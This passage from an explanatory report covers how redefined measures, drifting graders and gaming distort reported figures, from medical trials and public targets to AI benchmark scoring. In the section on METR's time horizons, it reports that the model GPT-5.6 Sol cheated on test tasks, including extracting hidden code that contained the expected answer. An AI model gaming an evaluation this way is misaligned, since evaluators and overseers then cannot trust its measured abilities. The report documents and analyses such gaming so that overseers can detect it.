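Both trials at least told readers about the main changes. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) studied how often trials fail to do this. The team examined all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They compared the outcomes in each report with those in the pre-trial protocol or, when no protocol was public, with those in the trial's registry entry. If investigators had changed an outcome and disclosed the change, the team counted it as correctly reported, because there are often good reasons for a change.

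Of the 97 primary outcomes that investigators had specified in advance, 76% appeared correctly in the reports. Four outcomes appeared as secondary outcomes instead, and 19 did not appear at all. Only 55% of the specified secondary outcomes appeared. The reports also contained 365 new outcomes that the investigators had not declared as new, more than five per trial.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with undeclared discrepancies.

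| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *Journal of the American Medical Association* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

The *British Medical Journal* published the team's letters only as online comments, but formally corrected one trial. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish them. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial. The two journals that rejected every letter also said they lacked space for all the planned outcomes, which is odd because the reports included so many unplanned ones. Editors at *Annals* made the best objection, that an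 outcome chosen in advance can turn out to be a poor one and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". That is a good argument for changing an outcome, but not for concealing the change.

These figures count changes that investigators failed to declare. They don't show how often a change hid a bad result, because Goldacre and colleagues deliberately did not judge motives or whether a switch made the treatment look better. An earlier review they cite found eight studies on that question, in which switching favoured statistically significant outcomes in about half of the trials. The COMPare team added two outcomes to its own study at the end and declared both.

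All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting trials. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), replaced the 2010 checklist. Item 10 requires investigators to report important changes made after the trial began, "including any outcomes or analyses that were not prespecified, with reason". The 2010 checklist had a separate item for changes to outcomes, but the explicit mention of analyses is new. It matters because investigators can alter a result by changing how they score or compare the same data. Investigators must also state where readers can find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan.

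CONSORT covers only reporting, so it does not forbid changes or set a standard for judging the reasons behind them. The 2013 PACE paper listed three changed thresholds and gave a reason for each, which largely satisfies item 10. But item 10 does not require a report to state who made the decision, when they made it, or what they had seen by then, and those facts made ACTT-1 easy to defend. An overseer who applies the rule to a public programme should require all three as well.

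### The target of 100,000 coronavirus tests

On 2 April 2020 Matt Hancock, then Britain's Health Secretary, set a goal of 100,000 coronavirus tests a day by the end of the month, when the country was doing about 10,000. On 1 May he announced a total of 122,347 for the day before. That total included 27,497 kits posted to people's homes and 12,872 sent to places such as care homes. Without these kits, the total was 81,978, about 18% short of the goal.

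John Newton, who coordinated the testing programme, denied that anyone had changed how tests were counted. He said the programme counted tests in its own laboratories when they were processed, and kits that left its control when they were sent out. His defence has some merit, because home testing had begun only days earlier and officials needed some rule for it. Counting each kit once, on dispatch, is at least simple, and the original goal had not specified what counted as a test.

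But because the rule counted kits on the day they were posted, officials could raise the figure for 30 April by posting more that day, whether or not anybody used them. The total would include 100,000 completed tests only if people eventually returned about 45% of the 40,369 kits and laboratories processed them. None of the kits posted that day could have been processed by midnight. Some kits from earlier in the week probably came back on 30 April, which would slightly raise the 81,978 tests counted without posted kits. By 2 May the daily figure had dropped to 76,496, even though it still included kits.

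The fall after the deadline is the strongest evidence. If the programme had simply grown to more than 100,000 tests a day, the number would probably not have peaked on the target date and fallen by over a third within two days. The reason for the change is also in doubt, because the department that had made the promise also decided how to count the kits, and its choice helped it. Still, even 81,978 was about eight times the number at the start of the month, so testing had grown enormously by either count.

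David Norgrove, chair of the UK Statistics Authority, the official watchdog for government figures, wrote to Hancock on 11 May to ask for clearer definitions of the testing targets. After Hancock replied on 27 May, Norgrove sent a second letter on 2 June. He objected that the headline total combined tests carried out with tests posted, and that there were no data on how many posted tests people had completed. He wrote that the aim seemed to be "to show the largest possible number of tests, even at the expense of understanding". Publishing the two counts separately would have solved the problem whatever the officials' motive, so Norgrove did not need to establish when they had decided to combine the counts.

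### What timing cannot show

Honest changes also cluster around deadlines, because many people first read a definition closely, and notice its faults, when they are about to report against it.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 programmes redefine a measure, and 25 of them do it to hide a shortfall. Of those 25, 20 make the change in the last month before a deadline, as do 15 of the other 75. So 20 of the 35 programmes that make a last-minute change are hiding a shortfall. The timing raises the probability from 25% to 57%, which justifies an investigation but not an accusation. The same caution applies to the AI company Anthropic, which changed its safety policy in May 2025, shortly before it released a new model.

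The timing of a change is evidence about its motive, but a change made for a bad motive can still improve the measure. If officials in the electricians' programme lowered the pass mark to 60 only because they were about to miss their target, people who scored 65 would be no less safe working on a fuse box. Similarly, the soundness of the 2010 study of fatigue did not depend on whether the PACE investigators read it before or after they saw their results. To judge the new measure, an overseer needs evidence independent of the disputed result, such as how electricians with different scores perform at work, or what healthy people of the patients' age score on the same questionnaire.

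Good timing does not make a measure good either. The ACTT-1 statisticians chose days to recovery as the measure without seeing any results, but doctors cannot tell from recovery time whether the drug saves lives. By day 29, 11.4% of patients on remdesivir had died, compared with 15.2% on placebo, a difference that could have been due to chance.

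## Detecting drift and gaming when the written definition stays the same

The PACE and ACTT-1 investigators left protocols and amendments that outsiders could date and compare. An examiner who slowly becomes more lenient, or a training centre that waits for a good moment to report its results, changes a figure without changing any document. To find such changes, an overseer has to re-examine the cases behind the figure or compare it with a figure the programme doesn't control.

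### Judgements that shift as cases become rarer

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) produced drift in a laboratory. In the first of seven experiments, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, one at a time and decided whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, that share fell in steps after the 200th dot and stayed at 6% from the 351st onward.

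Over the last 200 dots, the first group judged each shade as it had at the start. The second group began to call some mid-range shades blue that it had earlier called not blue. Similarly, when threatening faces became rare, participants began to see milder faces as threats, and when unethical research proposals became rare, participants began to reject ambiguous ones. A sudden drop in frequency had the same effect as a gradual one. When blue dots became more common instead, participants' idea of blue narrowed.

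Telling people that blue dots would become rarer did not prevent the shift. In another experiment, researchers asked some participants to judge the same colour the same way throughout, and told some of those that the five most consistent people would win $10. The estimated shift was about 30% smaller with both the instruction and the prize than with neither, but about 27% larger with the instruction alone. According to Medical Xpress (2018), Gilbert said that no one yet knows what can prevent the problem.

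This kind of drift hides both improvement and decline. If dangerous wiring becomes rare in the electricians' programme, examiners may begin to fail untidy work they would once have passed, and the pass rate will understate the improvement. If dangerous wiring becomes common, they may fail only the worst of it, and the pass rate will hide part of the shortfall. A flat pass rate is therefore weak evidence that performance has stayed the same.

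An examiner with a marking guide has clearer criteria than a student judging a dot, so the effect may be smaller in practice. It may even reverse. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in most research on visual search, people become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target when targets are rare, and they miss more targets. An inspector looking for rare faults could therefore become too lenient. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a listing by a group that promotes reproducible research, nominates the 2018 study for replication and asks for collaborators. An overseer has to measure the direction of any drift rather than assume it.

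### Graders who revise their criteria while grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners judge the output of an AI language model. The standard task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The participants chose criteria, marked outputs as good or bad, and used a tool that turned the criteria into automatic checks.

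Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistake, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, required the extracted entities to be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with a single exception, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to pass those in which most entities were proper nouns. An output with four proper nouns and one ordinary noun would fail under the first reading and pass under the second, though the wording of the criterion would be the same.

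Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". They argue that nobody can settle the criteria completely before seeing the outputs, because grading is how people find out what they want. Some participants changed their earlier grades. Another wanted to stay consistent with previous grades, and twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable.

A study of nine people, in sessions of about an hour, showed that some drift reflects learning, and a grader who discovers that a rule is unworkable ought to change it. The error comes from combining grades given under the early reading with grades given under the later one. A programme can avoid this by grading a pilot batch, writing down the criteria that emerge, and then grading everything again, including the pilot. One participant thought that everyone should have to look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. The study was too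 small and too short to show how common drift is or how far it moves a score.

### Re-grading old work blind

The dot experiments could detect drift because the same shades appeared early and late. An overseer can similarly have stored work graded again. Suppose the electricians' examiners passed 40% of a sample of 200 pieces of wiring in the first year and 52% of another 200 in the fifth. The overseer removes the names and dates from photographs of all 400, shuffles the photographs, and asks the current examiners to grade them.

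| Work from | Original pass rate | Blind re-grade |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 40% | 48% |
| Year 5 | 52% | 52% |

The reported 12-point rise consists of 4 points of better work (52 − 48) and 8 points of drift (48 − 40). The calculation is the same as for a redefinition, with today's examiners in place of the new rule.

The second row also guards against a false alarm about drift. Re-graders may be more lenient simply because photographs hide a loose connection that the original examiner could feel. They would then probably pass more of the fifth-year work too, but they did not. Shuffling matters because the mix of good and bad work can itself shift people's judgement. The grading is no longer blind if an old type of cable reveals the year.

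None of this is possible if the programme has thrown the old work away. In future, it would take less work to keep 50 pieces and add them, unannounced, to each year's batch.

A second rater catches a different fault. Two examiners grade the same sample separately, and the overseer compares their agreement with what chance would produce:

**agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

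If two examiners each pass 90% of the work at random, they will both pass 81% of it and both fail 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Observed agreement of 82% then gives a chance-corrected score of zero. If each passes half the work, chance agreement is 50%, and the same 82% gives a score of 0.64. A low score can be a false alarm when nearly all the work is good, because there are few failures to agree on.

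Two raters who have drifted in the same way will still agree with each other, so one of them should come from outside. New advisers graded Afghan units lower than their predecessors had. If both had graded the same units for a period, comparing their grades would have shown how much of a fall in grades was due to the change of adviser.

### Timing the exits in American job training

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) funded local job-training centres in the United States, and centres that met their performance standards usually received extra money. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) describes this system as one of the most studied of its kind, partly because a randomised trial also tested whether the training worked.

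A trainee's result counted in the year the centre recorded their exit, and centres had some freedom to choose the date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a centre needs 60% of its leavers to have jobs. By mid-June, just before the award year ends, it has recorded 100 exits, 62 of them into jobs. Ten more people have finished training without finding work.

| What the centre does | Share with jobs this year | Standard of 60% |
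|---|---|---|
| Records the ten in June | 62 of 110 = 56% | Missed |
| Records the ten in July | 62 of 100 = 62% | Met |

A centre with 45 successes out of 100 has the opposite incentive. It will miss the standard whatever it does, so it may as well record all ten failures in June and start the new year without them. Neither choice changes who has a job. Combining two consecutive years removes most of the effect, because exits that a centre moves from June to July still count in the total.

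In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) tested whether gaming was harmless bookkeeping or took resources such as staff time away from productive work. They found that gaming had a negative effect on the programme's true goal.

Centres could also raise their results by choosing whom to enrol, because most of the standards rewarded the level a trainee reached rather than the gain from training. One applicant might have an 80% chance of a job without the course and 85% with it, while another's chance rises from 20% to 50%. Enrolling the first improves the centre's figures more, even though the second gains six times as much. Economists call choosing applicants like the first "cream skimming".

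In an earlier working paper with the same title as the 2011 book, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith found that cream skimming made little difference to efficiency in either direction. The book adds that eligibility rules and applicants' own choices also affected who took part, so a favourable mix of trainees does not prove that staff selected them. It also identifies an incentive to report poor results early, to leave room for later improvement. An overseer should therefore examine surprisingly low results in the first year as closely as surprisingly high results in the last.

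### Testing whether a measure's link to real value weakens

In Courty and Marschke's *A General Test of Gaming*, the two economists propose a way to detect gaming that nobody can observe directly. A rise in the measure is not enough, because harder work and gaming both produce one. But harder work should also raise what the programme is for, whereas gaming raises only the number. The test has four steps:

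1. Estimate each centre's real value independently. For job training this means the earnings or employment that the training added, ideally from a randomised trial.
2. Take a period in which the measure carried no reward, and calculate its correlation with real value. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 is none.)
3. Calculate the correlation again for a period in which the measure carried a reward.
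4. If the correlation has fallen, infer gaming.

Their data, from a public-sector organisation, were consistent with the hypothesis. The test is in effect a direct check of Goodhart's law for a single measure.

A small model shows when the inference is safe. Let a centre's reported result be its real value plus random noise, plus whatever it adds by gaming, with all three unrelated to one another. The correlation between the result and real value is then:

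**correlation = √(variance of real value ÷ variance of reported result)**

Variance is a measure of how much centres differ from one another. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Situation | Variance of real value | Variance of noise | Variance of gaming | Variance of reported result | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Some centres game more than others | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.58 |
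| Every centre games by the same amount | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Weak centres catch up, nobody games | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.58 |

The test misses gaming that inflates every centre's result equally, because the correlation doesn't change. It also raises a false alarm when weak centres genuinely improve, because differences in real value shrink while the noise stays the same. The correlation then falls by exactly as much as it does under uneven gaming. The last column doesn't distinguish these two cases, but the variance of reported results does. It rises from 2 to 3 with uneven gaming and falls to 1.5 when weak centres catch up.

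The test also requires a measure that was informative at the start. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith found that the short-run results used to monitor job training were weakly, and sometimes perversely, related to long-run benefits. A correlation that starts at 0.1 has little room to fall, and such a measure needs replacing whether or not anyone is gaming it.

Few programmes have a randomised trial for the first step, but an overseer without one can still look for signs of gaming in the reported results.

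### Bunching just above a threshold

If a score of 70 brings a qualification and 69 brings nothing, an examiner who wants to help has most reason to do so at 68 or 69. The totals then show a gap just below the threshold and a heap just above it. These invented counts come from the electricians' exam:

| Score | 66 | 67 | 68 | 69 | 70 | 71 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 21 | 20 | 9 | 4 | 44 | 23 | 19 |

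The neighbouring scores suggest about 20 trainees at each mark. Together, scores of 68 and 69 have 27 fewer trainees than expected, while 70 and 71 have 27 more. So about 27 people probably passed because somebody raised their marks to 70 or 71.

Nudging isn't always dishonest. The exam board may have a policy of marking near misses a second time, or may let trainees who just fail retake one task. Examiners may also like round numbers. To check for rounding, an overseer can look for heaps at 60 or 80, where nothing depends on the score. If there are heaps there too, the one at 70 is much weaker evidence of nudging. If the programme later moves its threshold to 65 and the heap moves with it, rounding can't explain it.

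The same check works on dates. In the job-training example, the overseer would plot exits by week and compare the share of leavers who had jobs in late June and early July. A centre that delays the exits of trainees without jobs will show a sharp drop in July. Seasonal hiring could produce part of that pattern, so the overseer would also compare the centre with others in the same area, particularly those far from the standard.

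Bunching reveals only behaviour that targets the threshold. Examiners who add five marks to everyone's score leave no gap and no heap.

### Placing school pass marks on a common scale

An outside measure can reveal that kind of general inflation. American states set their own school tests and decide what score counts as "proficient". A sample of pupils in each state also takes the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that the states don't control. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), part of the US Department of Education, uses NAEP to compare the states' pass marks.

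Yee and Cramer (2026) explain the method with an example in *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*. If 70% of a state's pupils are proficient on the state test, and the top 70% of its pupils on NAEP score 241 or more, the state's pass mark is equivalent to 241 on NAEP. The statisticians make this match within each school that took part in NAEP and then combine the schools. If a state lowers its pass mark and its pupils are no better at reading, more of them pass and the equivalent NAEP score drops.

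That report, published in February 2026, uses tests from 2022. For 2024, NCES has released only preliminary results, which give a band instead of a score. The bands are named after NAEP's levels, and in fourth-grade reading "NAEP Basic" starts at 208 and "NAEP Proficient" at 238. In these results, 46 of 51 states and territories fall in the Basic band for that grade and subject.

### Oklahoma's pass marks in 2024 and 2025

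Oklahoma rewrote its pass marks in 2024, but parents and schools saw the same label on the same scale of 200 to 399, so the definition appeared unchanged to them. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from KGOU's *Oklahoma's education department quietly made changes that will cause big jumps* (2024), and the 2025 figures come from KGOU's *Stricter scoring causes major drop in Oklahoma math, reading test results* (2025).

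| Share proficient in reading | 2023 | 2024, old marks | 2024, new marks | 2025, stricter marks again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third grade | Close to 28% | 28% | 51% | 27% |
| Fifth grade | 28% | 26% | 59% | – |

The fifth-grade rate rose 31 points between 2023 and 2024. It would have fallen 2 points under the old marks, and the new marks added 33. The third-grade rate fell 24 points the following year. If the restored marks match the old ones, only 1 point of that fall reflects a change in the pupils' reading.

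The state superintendent, Ryan Walters, explained the new marks by saying that Oklahoma had adopted new academic standards and the test had to follow them, KRMG reported. States often reset their marks for that reason, according to Marianne Perie, an assessment expert who had helped with Oklahoma's previous reset. That reset, in 2017, cut some pass rates by as much as 43 points. The state held press briefings beforehand and moved to a new score scale so that nobody would compare the two years, but it did neither in 2024.

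Davis-Becker, Buckendahl and colleagues judged in *Oklahoma 2024 Standard Setting Evaluation Report* that the teachers who recommended the new marks had followed an acceptable process, as far as the available documents showed. But the 2017 marks had been deliberately set to follow national standards, and nobody seems to have given the 2024 panel that aim. The state commission legally responsible for the marks saw only the final recommendations. News From The States reported that nobody had shown the commissioners how far the new marks would move Oklahoma from the national standards.

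The commission rejected the 2024 marks the following year. In *OSTP GRADES 3-8 SCORES DELAYED* (2025), the Oklahoma State Department of Education blamed this on a misunderstanding of the regulatory framework. One school superintendent had told KGOU that the old marks were too high and the new ones might give a more accurate picture. He may be right, since a state doesn't have to copy NAEP.

Oklahoma's NAEP results are an independent reason to doubt the leap. According to FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States*, the state's fourth-grade reading rate rose 24 points between 2022 and 2024, but its reading rate on NAEP fell. The mapping supports the same doubt, though less clearly. The 2022 scores below come from NCES's technical notes, and their bands follow from NCES's rules. Wisconsin, which also reset its marks and renamed its levels in 2024, is included for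 comparison.

| State pass mark | NAEP equivalent, 2022 | Start of "NAEP Proficient" | Band, 2022 | Band, 2024 (preliminary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma, grade 4 reading | 240 | 238 | Proficient | Basic |
| Oklahoma, grade 4 maths | 245 | 249 | Basic | Basic |
| Oklahoma, grade 8 reading | 276 | 281 | Basic | Basic |
| Oklahoma, grade 8 maths | 298 | 299 | Proficient | Basic |
| Wisconsin, grade 4 reading | 228 | 238 | Basic | Basic |
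| Wisconsin, grade 4 maths | 246 | 249 | Basic | Basic |
| Wisconsin, grade 8 reading | 281 | 281 | Proficient | Basic |
| Wisconsin, grade 8 maths | 302 | 299 | Proficient | Basic |

Each state dropped a band in two of the four tests. But bands can hide large changes and exaggerate small ones. A fourth-grade reading mark could fall from 237 to 209 and stay in Basic. In 2022, Oklahoma's eighth-grade maths mark was 298, a point below the Proficient line, but the full report placed it in the Proficient band because it allows for a margin of error. The preliminary method appears not to allow for this, so the same mark could have dropped a band without changing. In the last edition, results for 11 states changed between the preliminary and final versions.

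### When the yardstick measures something different

An equivalent score can also fall when the pass mark hasn't changed. McGrath (2026), in *Comparing States' Standards for Proficiency in Math and Reading*, estimates that state marks tended to drift down the NAEP scale between 2022 and 2024. He attributes this to state tests showing more progress than NAEP did, as schools became familiar with the tests that mattered most to them.

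The size of the fall in the equivalent score helps to separate the explanations. McGrath gives NAEP's standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread, as 40 points. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that a quarter of a state's pupils pass. If the pass rate rises by 5 percentage points while NAEP scores stay the same, the equivalent score falls by about 6 points. If the pass rate rises by 24 percentage points, as in Oklahoma, the equivalent score falls by about 26. Familiarity with a test could plausibly explain a 6-point fall over two years, but hardly a 26-point fall.

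A small fall is harder to interpret. Pupils may have learned things that the state teaches and NAEP doesn't test, which is real progress, or teachers may have drilled them in the kinds of question that the state test uses most, which is gaming. Yee and Cramer also list random variation in the samples of pupils and questions as a cause. The technical notes include a warning for any state where differences between the two tests account for more than half of the variation in the match.

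Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard, has used audit tests to look for score inflation, a rise in scores that exceeds the rise in what pupils know. The auditor gives a sample of pupils a second test of the same material, with questions in a form that their teachers had no reason to practise with them. Suppose the pass rate rises from 50% to 62% on the state test over four years, but from 46% to 49% on the audit test. The gains are 12 points and 3 points, so up to 9 points of the reported progress may be inflation.

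The auditor needs results from both years. In the final year alone, the 13-point gap between the two tests could simply mean that the audit questions were harder, and 4 points of it existed at the start. Pupils may also try less hard on a test that doesn't count. If they were equally careless in both years, comparing gains removes most of the effect, but if their effort on the audit has declined, the audit will show inflation where there is none. Mixing the unfamiliar questions into the regular test avoids this, because pupils can't tell which ones belong to the audit. The auditor has to write new questions each time, since teachers will soon start to practise any they have seen.

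## Changed scoring in AI capability tests

Most tests of AI models, known as benchmarks, give a model a set of tasks, such as maths problems or faulty programs to repair, and report the share it gets right. The people who run these tests often change the tasks, the scoring rule or the harness (the software that runs the model on the tasks) within months.

### Which direction is convenient

Most of the officials in the earlier cases stood to gain from a higher figure, but whether an AI developer does depends on the test. A high score on a coding benchmark helps to sell a model. The developer may prefer a low score on a test of whether the model could help someone build a weapon, because a high score can oblige it to apply stronger safeguards. An overseer should therefore be most suspicious of changes that raise scores on tests that help to sell a model, or lower scores on tests that can trigger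 stronger safeguards.

SWE-bench consists of real faults from open-source software, and a model passes a task if its repair passes the project's own automatic tests. Developers quote their SWE-bench scores when they launch models, but coding ability also matters for judging risk. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up set of 500 tasks, partly because faulty tests could lead it to underestimate or overestimate a model's abilities in important risk categories. Its model GPT-4o had scored 16% on the original tasks and scored 33.2% on the cleaned set with the same harness. A customer might think the new set inflated the score, but a safety evaluator would see that the original tasks had understated the model's ability by half.

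### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose a task has L steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and the steps are independent. If the grader gives credit only when the whole answer is right, then:

**score = p^L**

| Success rate per step | Score with 10 steps | Score with 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | about 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

A model that improves from 90% to 95% accuracy per step moves from 35% to 60% on ten-step tasks when scored on whole answers. With credit for each step, the same improvement would be a rise of only 5 points. If the grader switched from step-by-step credit to whole-answer scoring between the two models, the published figure would fall from 90% to 60%, although the newer model is better. The change in scoring lowers the newer model's result by 35 points, which hides its 5-point gain.

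The last column matters most for dangerous capabilities. A model that scores 0.5% on a 50-step cyberattack may already get nine steps in ten right, even though its score makes it look harmless. Two further improvements of a few percentage points in per-step accuracy would raise its score to 61%. Evaluators who keep the step-by-step results can anticipate this rise. The formula shows the rough shape of the curve but doesn't forecast actual scores, because real steps aren't independent and a model that checks its work can recover from a mistake.

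Some researchers had reported that language models gained "emergent" abilities, which seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain size. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) popularised the argument that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. It showed that some of them turned into smooth curves when the same answers earned partial credit. However, all-or-nothing scores may be the ones users care about, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Du and colleagues (2024) also found that some abilities appeared abruptly even under smooth scoring, once a model's training error had fallen below a certain level.

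### Automatic graders and human reviewers

Changing who or what scores a test can affect the result as much as changing the scoring rule. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written repairs to SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each repair. They would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the automatic tests, some for poor style and others for not fixing the fault (METR, 2026).

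Reviewers are also inconsistent. When METR gave the same maintainers 47 human-written repairs that the projects had accepted, the maintainers approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the approval rates by 68%, so that a model with 34% approval scored 50%. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the maintainers' scores and the higher automatic scores from 35 points to 24.

The study is only weak evidence that progress is slower than automatic scores suggest. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study also gave the models one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after comments. It is still good evidence that a 60% score does not mean 60%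 of the repairs are usable.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure expresses a model's ability in hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model should succeed half the time. It is a measure of difficulty, and a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. METR calculates it in four steps:

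1. It collects tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on them. If it has no reliable times for a task, it estimates one.
2. It has the model attempt each task several times.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time.
4. It finds the point where the curve crosses 50%.

METR (2026) set out the curve in a post that March. In a slightly rearranged form it is:

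**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)**

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting that chance to 80% gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon, worked back from METR's other figures, was about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. The same test results therefore support a claim of about twelve hours or about one hour, depending on how often the reader needs the model to succeed.

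The 50% horizon can also fall when a model's results improve. METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real record. The 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled. With no failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could be steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

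In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon under three rules:

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
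|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | – |

Each rule has a drawback. A model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

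METR had adopted the first rule before it tested Sol, so it did not choose the rule to fit the result. Publishing the alternatives let readers see how much the result depended on the rule. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that, depending on the rule, Sol ranks either below or far above Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

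METR did not treat any of the three figures as robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had supplied the benchmark scores, so they were not independent evidence. METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

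Records of real work could be a better check on the horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks badly overstate the length of task that models can handle. By his account, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is a serious objection to using METR's figures to forecast office work, and METR warns that its tasks are tidier than most jobs. But staff may give models harder work as the models improve, which would hold the success rate down. The companies also decide what to record and publish.

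### Two harnesses on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two best scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the harness. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. The table shows four of the six reasoning-effort settings that ARC Prize tried, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

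| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 36 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 81 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 62 points |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, so the gap between them differs slightly from the effect of the harness at either setting.

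OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opened with the 99.9%. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people, including TNW itself, compared it with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored under the Standard harness. Of the 92-point gap, 55 points came from the newer model (62.7 − 7.8) and 37 from the different harness and effort setting (99.9 − 62.7).

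Sol's score with the adapter on the same tasks is missing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's launch, provides a partial substitute. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept its reasoning and compressed its history. Splicing, as with the British Army figures, gives a rough estimate for the unpublished games. Adding the 25-point gain to 7.8% gives 33%, and multiplying 7.8% by the ratio of the two public scores gives 22%. Astra would then be ahead of Sol by 67 to 77 points under the adapter, compared with 55 under the Standard harness. So Astra was far better than Sol under either definition, but by less than the popular comparison implied.

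OpenAI's reason for the change was that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The company's products do neither, so the official score understated what customers would get. The reason is sound, but OpenAI looked for it because Sol's score was puzzlingly low, and a developer is less likely to investigate a puzzlingly high score. ARC Prize also has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple conditions. It has promised to report results from both harnesses, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the difference.

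Other models may gain as much. Strands Agents claims that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. This is a vendor's own result, and the comparison is fair only if both runs used the same games.

The adapter score is the better measure of what a product can do, and the standard score is better for comparing companies. For a dangerous-capability test, the strongest harness is usually the right choice, because an attacker would use it. A developer that argues for a richer harness on a puzzle benchmark should accept the same argument for a hacking test, where a higher score is unwelcome.

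### Revised task sets

Evaluators made or proposed five important revisions in the first seven months of 2026.

| Revision | Stated reason | Old models re-scored | Does the trend survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Time Horizon 1.1 | Too few long tasks, some faulty ones | 14 of 33 | Yes, but recent growth looks faster |
| METR's March correction | Mistake in fitting the curve | All, from existing results | Yes, with recent models up to 20% lower |
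| FrontierMath version 2 | Errors in 42% of problems | A selection | Rankings broadly similar, scores higher |
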